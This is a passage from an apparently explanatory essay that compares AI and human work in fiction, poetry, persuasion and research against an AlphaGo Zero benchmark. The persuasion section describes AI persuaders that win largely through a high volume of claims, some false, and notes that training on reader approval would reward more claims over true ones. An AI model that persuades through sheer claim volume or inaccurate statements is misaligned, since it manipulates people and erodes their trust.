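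It doesn't apply to the experts' result. Their agreement score was 0.67, so they mostly saw the same differences, but they still preferred the AI text only slightly more often than the human one. With prompting alone, the AI text did clearly worse than the human text among experts, and about as well or slightly better among general readers. After the extra training, it had a small lead among experts and a larger one among general readers.

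The human opponents were talented writers imitating authors such as Atwood and Han Kang. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that they couldn't use the original authors' passages because judges might have recognised them or found them online. The winning model had also trained on everything each author had published, while the writers received 20 excerpts with their instructions. Because it learned from human work, the model resembles AlphaGo Lee much more than AlphaGo Zero. A 450-word passage also can't show whether a writer can sustain a plot.

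The difference between the two groups of readers also shows how training on approval could go wrong. Experts disliked the prompted texts, partly for their clichés, but general readers did not. Training a system only on general readers' judgments would have done little to remove the clichés.

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University compared complete stories, three from established literary journals and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. According to LiFO's *Έρευνα*, a Greek news report on the study, 1,682 adults each read one story, and they rated ChatGPT's stories higher for interest and quality. In two further experiments, 905 people read one story of each kind and tried to identify the one written by a human. About 40% succeeded in one experiment and 52% in the other.

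This result puts the machine ahead among general readers, but it rests on only six stories. The journals had also chosen their stories for a different audience, and ease of reading may explain part of the difference. Readers again rated stories higher when they were labelled as human, whoever had written them. The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine* quotes the researchers' summary: "People actually prefer AI-generated stories while believing that these stories are worse."

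Winning a literary prize may be a harder test, but nobody knows whether a machine has won one. In 2026 readers accused three of the five winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and a detection program also indicated that they had. A separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*.

### Poetry

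In most studies of AI poetry, readers judge whether a human or a machine wrote each poem, and they cannot reliably tell. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 readers judged six poems each. They labelled 54% of the poems by established poets as human, and 52% of the machine's poems. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people judged the source correctly only 44.69% of the time. Answering "AI" every time would have been correct 75% of the time, because three quarters of the poems came from AI.

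Such tests can't reveal a lead, because a machine that wrote far better poems than any person might become easier to identify and would then seem to do worse. Ratings of quality are more useful, and the AI's 1.12-point advantage in *Beauty Is Human* is a clear lead for the poems in that study. The readers also tended to assume that a poem they liked was human. Each additional point they gave a poem raised the chance that they would call it human by about 11 percentage points, even though they liked the AI poems more on average.

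With only ten poems, a different selection could easily change the result. Earlier research was also less favourable to AI. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reviews this research and cites a study that found AI poems less varied than human ones in several respects, including their meaning. Comparisons of single poems would miss this, because a machine could win each one with much the same poem, and readers would notice only if they read several together.

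### Persuasion

Researchers avoid some of these problems if they measure what people do instead of asking which text is better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who held text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation about it. The researchers then subtracted the change in agreement after a chat unrelated to politics.

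| Human persuaders | Average effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Each person's answer is noisy, but the noise averages out over thousands of conversations, so it doesn't limit the measured difference the way it does when people must choose between two texts.

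This is a clear lead, and a large one by human standards. The debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than random people, and the AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters. In Go, by contrast, a beginner is more than 30 ranks below the best players, with each rank worth roughly one handicap stone, while KataGo is about two stones ahead of Shin Jin-seo. However, random adults aren't beginners at persuasion, because they have argued with people all their lives.

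In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The lead came mostly from speed. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. So the AI hadn't found arguments that champions had missed, or at least not enough to matter, and its advantage is closer to computing power than to a deeper understanding of how people change their minds.

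The results also show how approval can mislead. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people's sense that their partner had lied hardly varied with the share of false claims. Training a system on these people's reactions would strongly reward making more claims but only weakly reward making true ones.

Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the first three experiments again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the AI's lead was only 1.5 points. The effect on donations had disappeared for both.

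### Research ideas and research

People can also judge a research idea either at once or after seeing what it leads to. Si, Hashimoto and Yang did both in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned each of 43 ideas for research on language models to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had produced the other 19. Expert reviewers then assessed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

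| Overall score out of 10 | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone carried them out | 5.38 | 4.60 |
| Afterwards | 3.41 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas as written proposals, but lost that lead once they were carried out. The final difference of 0.56 points in favour of people could be chance, so it is fair to conclude that the AI ideas were about as good as the human ones, or possibly slightly worse. But the AI ideas' scores dropped by about 2 points and the human ideas' by only 0.6, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Reviewers had given the AI credit for ideas that sounded good. If Si and colleagues had stopped at the first round, as earlier work did, they would have reported that the AI's ideas were better than the experts'.

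Kirgis and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 carry out entire research projects. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each, and $3,000 of credit for running the model. The papers' own authors graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

This is a clear deficit. The AI managed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but it dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours because of small, weak tests. It asked other AI programs to review its drafts, and they made many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made. It responded by adding caveats to its claims instead of rethinking the research. It finished with more than half of its credit unspent.

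The reviewers may have been stricter because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Two papers are also a very small sample. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, so a fault in the setup is a less likely explanation. In this research, unlike in formal mathematics, the AI had no outside check on whether an answer was good enough, and it judged this poorly itself.

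### What would a result like AlphaGo Zero's look like?

None of these studies tested a machine against the best human work at full length. A result closer to AlphaGo Zero's would first require a complete novel by a system that had never trained on human fiction. That is hard to arrange because the system has to learn language from people's writing, and even ordinary writing is full of stories. It could at least learn from non-fiction and then improve through readers' reactions to its own attempts.

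The machine's work would compete against new, unpublished novels by leading authors who had as much time as they wanted. Large panels would read both without knowing the source, and nearly all the readers, including experts, would have to prefer the machine's. The system must also not have trained on these readers' tastes. Otherwise it might have found a weakness in one set of judges that has little to do with good writing, much like KataGo's weakness to the ring. A year later, the researchers would ask the readers which of the books they had remembered, reread or given to a friend.

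For research, the equivalent would be to take a few hundred machine projects and a few hundred by leading scientists, then count after five years how many of each group's results other people had built on.

AlphaGo Zero also played moves that went against advice experts trusted, and the experts changed how they played. No preference test can show that kind of influence. The equivalent in writing might be a machine breaking a rule that every creative writing course teaches, and human authors then writing better books by breaking it too. Persuasion is the only field here where anyone has tried to teach people what the machine does. The elite debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point,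 which could be chance.
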